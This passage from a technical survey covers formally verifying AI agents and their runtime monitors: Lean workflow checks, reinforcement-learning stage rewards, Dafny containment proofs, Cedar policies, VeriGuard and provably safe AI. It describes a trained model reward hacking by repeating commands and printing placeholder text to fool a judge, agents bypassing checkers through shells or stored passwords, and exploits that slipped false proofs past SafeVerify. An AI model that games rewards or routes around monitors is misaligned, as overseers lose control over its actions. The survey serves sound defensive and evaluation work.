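The Lean version has a further problem. Wang and colleagues state LLMExec as an axiom about every step that anyone could define, including steps with impossible postconditions. Slightly simplified, and without the definitions of `Step` and `Env`, this lets one prove False:

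```
axiom llmExec (s : Step) (env : Env) (h : s.pre env) :
    ∃ env', s.post env env'

def impossible : Step :=
  { pre := fun _ => True, post := fun _ _ => False }

theorem broken (env : Env) : False :=
  (llmExec impossible env trivial).elim (fun _ h => h)
```

Any theorem that uses this axiom is therefore worthless as a proof. The experimental verdicts probably don't use it. In the paper's complete example, an ordinary program compares lists of conditions, and a theorem states that the program returned true. That theorem relies on `native_decide`, so readers have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. Stating LLMExec as a separate assumption for each step of a particular workflow would avoid the contradiction and let readers judge whether each assumption is plausible.

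Wang and colleagues chose dependent types because Lean can express nested data formats, recursive structures and statements about all possible situations. Their complete example, a five-step coding workflow, needs little of this. Most of its conditions require only that some text, such as the evidence that a fix works, isn't empty. An SMT solver or a short script could check those conditions.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) makes more use of Lean's generality, with a machine-checked theorem about how local guarantees combine in a hierarchy of agents. The paper does not yet provide a distributed implementation or a proof that one matches the theorem.

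### Do verified workflows work better?

Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 candidate workflows. For each of two benchmarks, they randomly chose three that passed the second layer and three that failed. Five models then ran them on 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers:

| Task | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference (95% interval) |
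|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 points (10.00 to 19.60) |
| Paper reading | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 points (5.66 to 13.07) |

GPT-5.5's ratings of the same workflows were a poor indicator of which coding workflows passed. It gave scores of 2, 0 and 8 to the three that passed, and 4, 5 and 8 to the three that failed.

Each benchmark had only six workflows, so one unusually bad workflow could account for much of a difference. Repairs to individual workflows provide more direct evidence. In one failing coding workflow, each step ran without the conversation history, so the verification step had no record of what the previous step had changed. Restoring the history raised GPT-5.2's success from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%.

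These results show that the check is useful for finding badly designed workflows. Passing it doesn't guarantee safety, since the verified coding workflows still failed on about 42% of problems. The results also don't show that Lean caused the improvement. Of the 40 paper-reading workflows, 21 failed verification, but only 8 failed without the design rules for whole workflows. Much of the benefit may come from good design rules, which people could also check in another language.

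Errors in the conditions seem to have mattered little. The researchers reviewed all 1,460 conditions in the 12 tested workflows and found 36 mistakes, mostly conditions that were too weak, but correcting them didn't change any verdicts.

A second tool, LeanEvolve, uses the third layer to rewrite a workflow after a failed run, then retries the problem. On the coding task, this solved a further 7.47% of the problems. Some of that gain may come from having another attempt, and the rewriting model could also use the benchmark's test results. In one run, Lean confirmed that the evidence for a fix wasn't empty, but two tests still failed. On paper-reading questions, without such feedback, rewrites guided by the third layer solved about 7 percentage points more of the initially failed cases than rewrites by a language model alone.

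### Turning the checks into training rewards

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses similar checks to train models by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earned a high reward. The training method compares 32 attempts at the same task. If the reward depends only on task success and all 32 attempts fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

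To distinguish between such attempts, the researchers divide each run into stages, such as reproducing a bug and fixing it, and check each stage's postcondition. The rewards are:

| | Stage passed | Stage failed |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Task not solved | −0.8 | −1.2 |

A pointless tool call, such as running the same command three times in a row, lowers the reward for that step to −1 unless it is already lower. These step rewards apply when no attempts succeed or at least 75% do; otherwise, the reward depends only on the outcome.

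The researchers trained two Qwen models this way and tested them on SWE-bench Verified and on two versions of TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks:

| Benchmark | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.0% → 64.2% | 83.0% → 84.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 19.3% → 32.8% | 64.7% → 68.2% |
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 16.1% → 29.5% | 69.6% → 77.3% |

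Any further training might have produced some of these gains. In shorter comparisons with the smaller model, training with stage rewards beat the best result from outcome-only training within 10 steps on coding tasks and within 30 on terminal tasks.

The stage checks were also easy to exploit. When the researchers removed the penalty for pointless calls, the model learned to repeat commands and print placeholder text, which satisfied the language model that judged some of the postconditions. It scored 49.4% on coding without the penalty and 56.0% with it. Even in the full system, a review by Claude Fable 5.1 found that 4.8% of the stage verdicts were wrong.

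The penalties Wang and colleagues describe depend only on simple patterns in a finished trace, which ordinary code can find, although they argue that SMT solvers struggle with rules about loops, which often require induction. They didn't test the same rewards without Lean, so the results don't show what dependent types contributed. The trained model also runs without these checks, so an airline using it would still need a monitor to stop it from cancelling the 30-hour reservation.

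## Verifying the software that enforces the rules

Runtime monitors can have bugs, so their code needs verifying too. This is much easier than verifying a language model, because a monitor's code is short and people can read it. But the proof has to hold for every action the model might propose.

### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, represent the language model in Dafny as a method with no body. Dafny knows only the method's return type, so it has to consider every value of that type. A small version for the cancellation rule looks like this:

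```
datatype Action = Cancel(id: nat) | Refuse

method {:extern} NextAction() returns (a: Action)

method Step(now: int, booked: map<nat, int>, flown: set<nat>)
    returns (cancelled: set<nat>)
  ensures forall id :: id in cancelled ==>
    id in booked && now <= booked[id] + 1440 && id !in flown
{
  var a := NextAction();
  cancelled := {};
  if a.Cancel? && a.id in booked
     && now <= booked[a.id] + 1440 && a.id !in flown {
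    cancelled := {a.id};
  }
}
```

`NextAction` stands for the model, and `extern` means other software supplies the method when the program runs. Times are in minutes. The `ensures` lines require every cancelled reservation to be at most 24 hours old and not yet flown.

If the model outputs a request to cancel the 30-hour-old reservation, the age test fails, so `cancelled` is empty and the postcondition holds. If a programmer deletes the age test, Dafny reports an error because `NextAction` could then return the number of an old reservation.

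Retraining the model or manipulating it with a prompt injection can't invalidate this proof, because the proof covers every value the model can return. The proof doesn't show that the customer wanted the cancellation, so the model could still cancel the wrong reservation if that reservation is eligible. Moon and Varshney also exclude properties of the model's text, such as truthfulness.

### Linking a short specification to a longer program

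A real agent framework also keeps a history and tracks which stage of a task it has reached. Moon and Varshney therefore describe two state machines. The specification $M$ contains only what the policy needs, and the implementation $I$ describes the framework's loop in more detail. They then prove that every step of the implementation corresponds to a step of the specification, which is called refinement:

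$$(s_M,s_I)\in R \,\wedge\, s_I \xrightarrow{a/e_I} s_I' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, s_M', e_M:\; s_M \xrightarrow{a/e_M} s_M' \,\wedge\, (s_M',s_I')\in R \,\wedge\, (e_M,e_I)\in Q.$$

$R$ defines which states match and $Q$ defines which effects match. Suppose the two machines are in matching states and the implementation responds to the model's action $a$ with the effect $e_I$. The specification must then be able to respond to the same action with a matching effect and reach a matching state. Both machines start in matching states, so by induction they stay matched for any sequence of actions.

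Dafny separately proves that the specification never produces a forbidden effect. To extend this guarantee to the implementation, it must also prove that any effect matching a permitted one is itself permitted. Otherwise someone could define $Q$ so loosely that a refusal in the specification matched a cancellation in the implementation.

### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines in which developers describe an agent as a graph of steps. The verified loop accepts four kinds of action. Its policy lets the agent read files only in its workspace folder, call only listed tools, and take at most a fixed number of steps. The loop rejects any other action, with no outside effect.

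Dafny proved that the loop obeys this policy and compiled the loop to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled code recorded only permitted effects.

The policy itself is fairly weak. The file rule in the published theorem requires each path to start with the name of the workspace folder. If this is a plain text comparison, `/workspace/../customers/passport.txt` passes, although the `..` leads out of the folder. Other software would have to resolve such paths first. The tool rule checks only the tool's name, so if `cancel` is allowed, the agent can cancel the 30-hour reservation. The method also allows rules about arguments and stored data, as in the Dafny example above, but somebody has to write them.

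### Specifications that require nothing

Language models wrote the PocketFlow specification and proofs. A model that has seen the code might write a specification that merely describes it, including its bugs. To prevent this, the step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and a template, but not the code. The result must then pass three tests:

1. Dafny can parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
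2. Dafny rejects the proof after the software has removed nearly all of the invariant and emptied the lemmas. If Dafny still accepted it, the specification would require too little.
3. Dafny rejects the proof after a language model has inserted a plausible mistake.

Moon and Varshney tried two workflows, each with the code hidden and with it visible. Everything passed the three tests, and Dafny verified each path through a workflow in at most 2.5 seconds, but one specification left out the key rule.

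That workflow lets an agent read documents from an approved list, while the template had fields only for files and tool calls. Because of this mismatch, the language model that could see the code left the list of tool calls empty. "Every recorded tool call is on the approved list" is true of an empty list, so the proof succeeded without restricting which documents the agent could read. When the code was hidden, the language model used the tool-call field to represent documents, and the proof did restrict them. Moon and Varshney suggest also testing that each such list can contain something.

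### Effects that bypass the checker

The guarantee also requires complete mediation, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can open a network connection without going through the verified loop, the proof doesn't cover what it sends. A very general tool causes much the same problem, since a policy that approves a tool for running shell commands permits anything the shell can do. Moon and Varshney recommend a narrow set of actions, with a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from bugs.

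But coding agents usually need a shell. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, records its system calls, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It uses the system calls to infer actions such as copying or uploading a file, and a policy engine written in Lean then decides whether to permit them. If the engine permits them, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

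Suppose an agent uploads a harmless file called `report.txt`, copies a confidential inventory into it, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second, because it labels the file as sensitive after the copy. A filter that checked only the command's text couldn't distinguish the two uploads.

On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. These figures exclude runs that used databases or background processes, and attacks that broke no rule about the flow of data. The Lean proofs don't cover the step from system calls to actions, which Sistla and colleagues checked by random testing. This step deliberately overestimates the flow of data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the data as having moved between them.

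### How Amazon tests Cedar against its proofs

Amazon uses both proof and testing to check Cedar, its language for access rules. In Cedar, a "forbid" policy overrides any "permit" policy. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the language in Lean and proofs that the order of the policies never affects a decision, that every decision finishes, and that a policy accepted by Cedar's validator never causes a type error. Cedar's developers first wrote a model in Dafny, but a proposal from Cedar (2023) recommended Lean as better suited to proofs about the language itself.

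Customers run a separate version written in Rust, which has 15,693 lines of code compared with the Lean model's 1,673. Amazon could have compiled the Lean model to C, but Lean has few libraries and the generated C is hard to debug. Tools for verifying Rust directly couldn't yet handle enough of the language. So Amazon generates millions of random policies and requests every day and checks that the two versions give the same answers.

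Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, and random testing found 21 more. In one case, the two versions measured the length of a text differently, and the developers eventually removed the feature. But the random tests missed a bug in the Rust version's `in` operator, which determines whether a user belongs to a group, because they never generated an input that revealed it. They also missed an endless loop in the validator, which the developers found while trying to prove that the validator always finishes. The theorems are therefore certain only for the Lean model, though the testing makes it likely that they hold for the Rust version too.

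Cedar ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation, which can surprise people who write policies. For example, one policy might permit all cancellations while another forbids them for customers who have flown. If the flight record is missing, the second policy causes an error, so Cedar ignores it and allows the cancellation. The validator catches policies that read an optional field without checking that it exists, but a "forbid" policy that makes this check still doesn't apply when there is no record. It is safer for the "permit" policy to require a record that the customer has not flown, as with the similar rules in NOMOS.

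### Comparing two versions of a policy

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) left loops out of their policy language, Cedar, partly so that software could translate every valid policy into a decidable SMT problem. Group membership was the hardest part to translate. Groups can contain other groups, but never in a circle. Stating this rule for all groups would need quantifiers, so the translation states it only for the users, groups and resources that the policy refers to. In their examples, translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

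A solver can check whether a change to a policy affects any request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a shop whose agent can apply bulk discounts. Let $q$ be the number of items ordered, and let $L$ mean that the order includes a limited-edition item.

- The old policy permits a discount if $q\ge50$, unless $L$.
- The new policy permits a discount if $q\ge50$, unless $L$ and $q>200$.

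The extra condition makes the new policy look stricter. To check this, the solver searches for a request that the new policy permits and the old one refuses:

$$\underbrace{q\ge50 \,\wedge\, \neg(L\wedge q>200)}_{\text{new policy permits}}\;\wedge\;\underbrace{\neg(q\ge50\wedge\neg L)}_{\text{old policy refuses}}.$$

The first part requires $q\ge50$, so the second part can hold only if $L$ is true. The first part then also requires $q\le200$. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, satisfies the formula, so the new policy gives discounts that the shop used to refuse.

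The solver also runs the opposite query. A request that the old policy permits has $q\ge50$ and no limited edition, and the new policy permits all of those, so the result is `unsat`. The two answers together give the verdict:

| New permits, old refuses | Old permits, new refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `unsat` | `unsat` | equivalent |
| `sat` | `unsat` | more permissive |
| `unsat` | `sat` | less permissive |
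| `sat` | `sat` | incomparable |

A mistake in the translation could make these verdicts wrong. Cutler and colleagues first proved the translation correct on paper, and the version in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* comes with a proof in Lean. But each new kind of analysis can introduce mistakes that testing may miss, so *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) provides a Lean framework for building verified analyses.

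Both versions could still differ from the English requirement. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, an example requires refunds to be "limited to $500 or less", but its code tests `amount < 500`, which refuses a refund of exactly $500. Comparing it with a version that used `<=` would find this case, but somebody would first have to write that version.

Cedar decides each request independently, so a more permissive policy never blocks a request that the old one allowed. This no longer holds when permissions can run out. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent whose first permission is to delete B once and whose second is to delete A once. The software uses the first permission that covers a request, so the agent can delete A and then B.

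Now suppose somebody widens the first permission from B to either A or B. Deleting A uses up this permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover B. The agent can also now delete A twice. Agenra, whose checker is also written in Lean, looks for a proof that every sequence of calls allowed by the old policy still works under the new one. In a test with 51 revisions written by the researchers, it approved all 21 that preserved those sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. An approved revision can still be unsafe. Raising a limit from one email to two, for example, breaks no old sequence but lets the agent send the email twice.

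### Cedar in front of an agent's tools

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents. Its policy feature uses Cedar to control tool calls, and it left its trial phase in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each call and blocks it unless a policy permits it. The gateway also hides tools that the policies never permit, so the model doesn't try to use them.

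An administrator can write the rules in Cedar or describe them in English for a language model to translate. A solver then checks the rules for mistakes, such as a policy that can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum".

AgentCore provides complete mediation only for tools behind the gateway. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the feature as intercepting all traffic through gateways. An agent that can also reach the booking system directly could therefore bypass every policy.

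The cancellation rule runs into another problem. In Cedar, it might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"CancelReservation",
  resource
) when {
  context.input.hoursSinceBooking <= 24 &&
  context.input.flown == false
};
```

According to the AWS documentation, the only context a policy can read is the arguments of the tool call. The agent supplies those arguments, so it could understate the reservation's age. The discount policy is less vulnerable if the tool uses the same quantity for the order, because an agent that exaggerates the quantity then has to order more items. But a false booking time doesn't change the reservation, so the airline should check the reservation's age inside the cancellation tool.

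AgentCore gets the user's identity from their login, which the model can't alter. Policies can also use scores from Amazon's content filters, as Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows. Cedar's proofs don't cover whether those scores are accurate.

### Generating a verified monitor: VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write the monitor's decision function. The process starts with a security request in English and a description of the agent:

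1. A language model writes a Python function that allows or denies an action. It also writes a list of logical constraints that the function should meet.
2. Another step looks for ambiguities in the request. A user can resolve them, or a language model chooses the most plausible reading.
3. A language model writes tests, and the system revises the function until it passes them or reaches a retry limit.
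4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model.

For the cancellation rule, Nagini could prove that the function never allows a cancellation when `hours` is above 24. But a language model wrote both the function and the constraints, so if it misread the policy as 48 hours, both might contain the same mistake. Miculicich and colleagues say that users need to check the constraints themselves.

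When the agent runs, another language model reads the agent's input and output and fills in the function's arguments. This step has the weakness described in "Checking each tool call before it runs". For example, a sample text in VeriGuard's prompt asks for an email to "Dona Jhonson" without giving an address, yet the expected output contains `dona@example.com`. A verified rule about permitted addresses would then check this made-up address.

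Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks that include prompt injections and false entries in an agent's memory. They compared it with a language-model judge that received the same information. Both reduced the share of successful attacks to zero, but agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard:

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, judge | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
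|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Much of this advantage may come from how VeriGuard responds to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, stopping the suspicious tool call without an explanation gave a completion rate of 44.6%, close to the judge's 40.2%. When VeriGuard also told the agent which policy it had broken and asked for a new plan, the rate rose to 63.3%. With the explanation alone, 11.9% of attacks succeeded because the agent could ignore it.

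VeriGuard also made no mistakes on a benchmark about access to hospital databases. On a benchmark about restricted web tasks, its accuracy was 95.1% to 97.2%, slightly below AGrail's 98.4%. AGrail uses a language model to check actions and stores a memory of past safety checks.

VeriGuard also measures the attack success rate as each step of its method is added. Generating the function reduced the rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate reached zero before the formal verification step. Formal verification therefore couldn't reduce it further on this benchmark. Measuring the benefit of verification would require attacks that get past a function that has already passed its tests.

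## Judging a claim that an agent is verified

Suppose a company offers an airline a customer-service agent that is "formally verified never to cancel an ineligible reservation". The airline can examine that claim in order, from the theorem to the software that checked its proof. This order saves effort because the quality of the proof checker hardly matters if the theorem is about something other than cancelling ineligible reservations.

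### What does the theorem state?

The airline should ask for the theorem itself, in its formal language, with an English translation beside it, because a theorem may cover only part of what a program does. The main theorem about lean-zip, the compression library from the section on dependent types, covers only compressing data and getting it back. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* explains that the part of the library that opens ZIP archives had no theorems. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash, even though the main theorem was true.

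The same attack also gives some of the best evidence in favour of proof, because about 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the verified code.

A theorem about an agent can have a similar gap. If the theorem covers only the `cancel` tool, an agent that also has a tool for changing reservations might remove every flight from a trip without calling `cancel`.

### Which model does the proof use?

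The attack on lean-zip also exposed a mismatch between a model and a machine. To store $n$ bytes, Lean's runtime reserves $n+24$, and it calculates that sum in 64 bits. For the largest possible $n$, the sum wraps around:

$$24+(2^{64}-1)\;\equiv\;23 \pmod{2^{64}}.$$

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more into them. Lean proofs assume the runtime is correct, so no proof about lean-zip could have revealed this overflow.

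For an agent, the model also includes the booking system. The airline should ask how the model measures time and whether it allows a passenger to board between the check and the cancellation.

### Which assumptions does it need?

The seller should list every assumption and give evidence for each. Some assumptions are easy to test. For example, *Soteria*'s proofs assume that its tools meet their contracts. The airline can test the tool that checks for flown flights by running it on reservations with missing or contradictory records.

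A proof can also assume most of what the airline wanted to find out. Lean4Agent, for example, assumes that the model can carry out any step correctly if it has the information the step needs. If the seller's proof assumes that the model applies the 24-hour rule correctly, the proof isn't evidence that the model does.

### Can anything bypass the check, and where do the facts come from?

A proof about a checker protects the airline only if every cancellation passes through that checker. To check this, the airline can list every password and access key that allows cancellations and find out which ones the agent could reach. An agent with a general-purpose shell and a stored database password could bypass the checker.

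The airline should also trace each variable in the formula to its source, since a value taken from the conversation may be false. An easy test is to book a ticket, wait 30 hours, and tell the agent "I booked it this morning".

### Who reviewed the specification?

Specifications are often wrong even when experts write them. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with an English description and a human-written specification. An AI system has to write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the human-written one. It then has to write a program and prove that the program meets the human-written specification.

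In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 work through the whole CLEVER benchmark and report any faults they found. The audit found 80 of the 161 human-written specifications to be arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted all of them.

In 48 of the 80 problems, the mistake was in the use of Lean. The most common one, in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, the cancellation rule is that if the agent cancels a reservation, then the reservation is eligible. With "and", it would mean that the agent cancels every reservation and that every reservation is eligible. No program can satisfy that while an ineligible reservation exists, such as one that is 30 hours old. The most common of the other errors was misreading the English, in 21 problems.

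Impossible specifications can even pass CLEVER's test of equivalence, which has the form

$$\forall f:\;\bigl(\forall x:\,P(f,x)\bigr)\;\Leftrightarrow\;\bigl(\forall x:\,Q(f,x)\bigr).$$

Here $f$ is a program, $x$ is an input, and $P$ and $Q$ are the two specifications. If no program can meet either $P$ or $Q$, both sides of the equivalence are false for every $f$, so the equivalence is true however different $P$ and $Q$ are. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind.

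Writing a program and proving it correct didn't reliably expose the faults either. Claude wrote programs and proved them correct for 34 of the problems with flawed specifications, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. This happened more often when the mistake weakened the specification, since a weak specification is easier to meet. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed most of the faults. Automated testing in an earlier study had flagged only 18 of the 161 problems.

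The airline should therefore ask who checked each formula besides the person or model that wrote it. It should also ask for one reservation that the formulas allow the agent to cancel, which would show that the specification can be satisfied, and one that they don't, which would show that the formulas rule something out.

### Which tools does the proof rely on?

A claim based on an SMT solver usually relies on the solver being right. Researchers who test solvers on random formulas have repeatedly found them returning `unsat` for satisfiable formulas. If a checker asserts `(not allowed)` and lets the call through on `unsat`, this error would make it allow a forbidden call.

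A proof certificate removes most of this risk. When a solver returns `sat`, it can supply the values, and anyone can substitute them into the formulas. When it returns `unsat`, some solvers can write out their reasoning for a much smaller program to check. For an unflown reservation booked 20 hours ago, the certificate would amount to this:

1. The query asserts "not allowed", and the record contains "not flown" and "hours = 20".
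2. The policy contains the clause "allowed, or hours > 24, or flown". The first and third alternatives are false, so hours > 24.
3. By arithmetic, hours = 20 contradicts hours > 24.

cvc5 can write proof certificates in the Alethe and LFSC formats. A small program can check a certificate by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones, without searching for a proof. But if the policy formula contains 48 hours instead of 24, the solver will produce an equally valid certificate for approving a cancellation that the actual policy forbids.

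For a proof in Lean, the quickest check is `#print axioms`, which reveals unfinished proofs and unusual assumptions. Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that relied on a function whose logical definition disagreed with its compiled code. When asked for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. The proof used this mismatch to derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from such a contradiction. `#print axioms` exposed the problem by listing a fourth axiom, added by `native_decide`, next to Lean's three standard ones.

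### Proofs from people one doesn't trust

An axiom list isn't enough if the author of a proof may be trying to cheat. *SafeVerify* is a program for this situation. It takes two compiled Lean files: a target, in which the customer writes the required statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, and the supplier's submission. It then does three things:

- It runs the contents of both files through the kernel again.
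- It confirms that the submission contains every statement in the target, and that the supplier hasn't changed any finished definition.
- It rejects any axiom beyond the three standard ones.

The second check would catch a supplier who had changed `MayCancel` to allow 48 hours. But SafeVerify doesn't check for the keyword `implemented_by`, which makes Lean run different code from the code the proofs describe. A supplier could use it to prove one version of `handle` correct and ship another that cancels everything. SafeVerify's documentation recommends searching the source code for such keywords separately.

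In *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, Hanson (2026) got another false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem past SafeVerify. The code used a low-level trick to create a malformed number, which the kernel then calculated was neither at most $2^{63}-1$ nor greater than it. The axiom list looked normal. SafeVerify was meant to reject the kind of unsafe definition the code used, but it looked for such definitions only after an earlier step had dropped them. Its maintainer fixed this within six hours.

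The exploit didn't work on Comparator, a sandboxed checker that Lean officially launched in June 2026. Comparator writes the submission out as text and reads it back in, which turned the malformed number into an ordinary one. A month later, however, Ramana Kumar's kernel bug did work against Comparator (Lean 2026 release notes). An axiom check wouldn't have helped either, because the resulting proof of False uses no axioms, according to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), which describes what appears to be the same bug. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after receiving the report (*postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*).

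How much checking an airline needs depends on who wrote the proof. If its own engineers wrote it, running `#print axioms` and rereading the theorem statement are probably enough. If the proof came from an unknown supplier, or from an AI system rewarded whenever a proof passes, the airline should use Comparator with an up-to-date independent kernel such as nanoda.

### When a score of 100% comes from the scoring

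Sellers will also quote test results, but a perfect score may mean only that the monitor works. *Soteria* reports no violations on 207 tasks with any of its four models. Its monitor blocks any call that would break a policy formula, and a run counts as compliant if it breaks none of those formulas. Any working monitor would score 100% on this measure, whatever the formulas contain.

Suppose the first version of the formulas forgets the rule about flown flights, and an agent tries to cancel a trip that the passenger has partly flown:

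| Formulas | What happens | Measured compliance |
|---|---|---|
| without the rule about flown flights | the cancellation goes ahead | 100% |
| with the rule | the monitor blocks the call | 100% |

The score can't distinguish the two versions. The example is close to what happened. The Soteria researchers write that, while auditing their results, "we corrected mis-encoded policy specifications and added missing ones". They deserve credit for disclosing this, and correcting a known mistake is sensible, but it means they fitted the formulas partly to the evaluation tasks. Their clause-by-clause review also covered only rules that the monitor can enforce on calls that change data, so a false promise in the agent's reply would not count as a violation.

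The 100% still shows that no bug in the monitor let a forbidden call through in these tests. The comparison with other guardrails is weaker evidence, because those guardrails were not designed to enforce Soteria's formulas. Its task completion rates are more informative, because they also depend on whether the database ends up as the benchmark's designers intended.

A better test would be to freeze the formulas, run the agent on new tasks, and have people who had never seen the formulas compare the transcripts with the English policy. Such independent evidence is scarce. Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine principal claims about verifying and controlling agents and gave seven the lowest grade. Each of the seven rested on one or two studies in narrow domains.

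### Can AI be provably safe?

Some researchers want to prove much more than that an agent follows an airline's rules. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* argues that the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI) is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. It also proposes extending proofs to physical machines, such as DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

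In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes software that examined a neural network that had learned to add, then wrote a Python program to do the same job. Dafny proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including numbers the network was not trained on. Tegmark calls this a toy example. He also proposes a law, similar to the one on medicines, that would ban AGI without a quantitative safety bound.

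Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such approaches with three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

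The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm instead of a certainty. The simulated car in a crosswind, from "Choosing what to verify", is a small example with all three components. Its equations of motion are the world model, staying on the road is the specification, and Marabou and Agda together are the verifier.

### The physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can build an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

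Biology is harder still. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. Dickson points to a leading simulation from 2022, which covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate data about its starting state, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and adds that biologists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA.

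One reply is that the proposals are narrower than this. A reader of Dickson's essay pointed out that proving a synthesizer can't make *certain* pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The synthesizer could check each requested sequence against a list of dangerous ones, and somebody could prove that its software never prints a match. That seems feasible and useful, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

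Omohundro replied in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems to be verifiable. He focuses on protecting infrastructure, such as software, cryptography and the chips that AI runs on. An untrusted AI could propose a design along with a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof before anyone used the design. Another reader objected that proving a program secure is much easier than proving it harmless to everyone else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a stranger's database. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program could contact.

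Defenders of the approach also argue that a world model needn't be exact if it includes too much rather than too little. For the car, this means allowing for stronger gusts than anyone expects. But the car's proof works only if four terms add up to less than 3 metres. Letting the wind change by 1.1 per step instead of 1 raises the total to as much as 3.1, and the proof fails. The designers would then need a better controller, a better sensor or a wider road. For a system as complicated as a human body, a model cautious enough to be safe might allow so many outcomes that nothing useful could be proved. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim otherwise.

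A guarantee about an AI system holds only while the world model is accurate, so it makes sense to monitor the system as it runs and compare the model with what actually happens. Soteria does this on a small scale when it stops a run because a tool's result contradicts the tool's contract. The same critic's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless is therefore weaker.

The disagreement is mostly about how much of the world a proof has to cover. In *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy propose a system in F* for an agent that manages conservation projects. One rule would prevent the agent from altering sensor data, and another would prevent it from revealing where endangered animals live. Both concern files and messages on a computer, which people know how to model. A third rule would require proof that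 a project is likely to have its intended effect, which needs an accurate causal model of an ecosystem. Dickson's objections apply fully to the third rule but hardly at all to the first.

### ARIA's change of course

The British research agency ARIA has been testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

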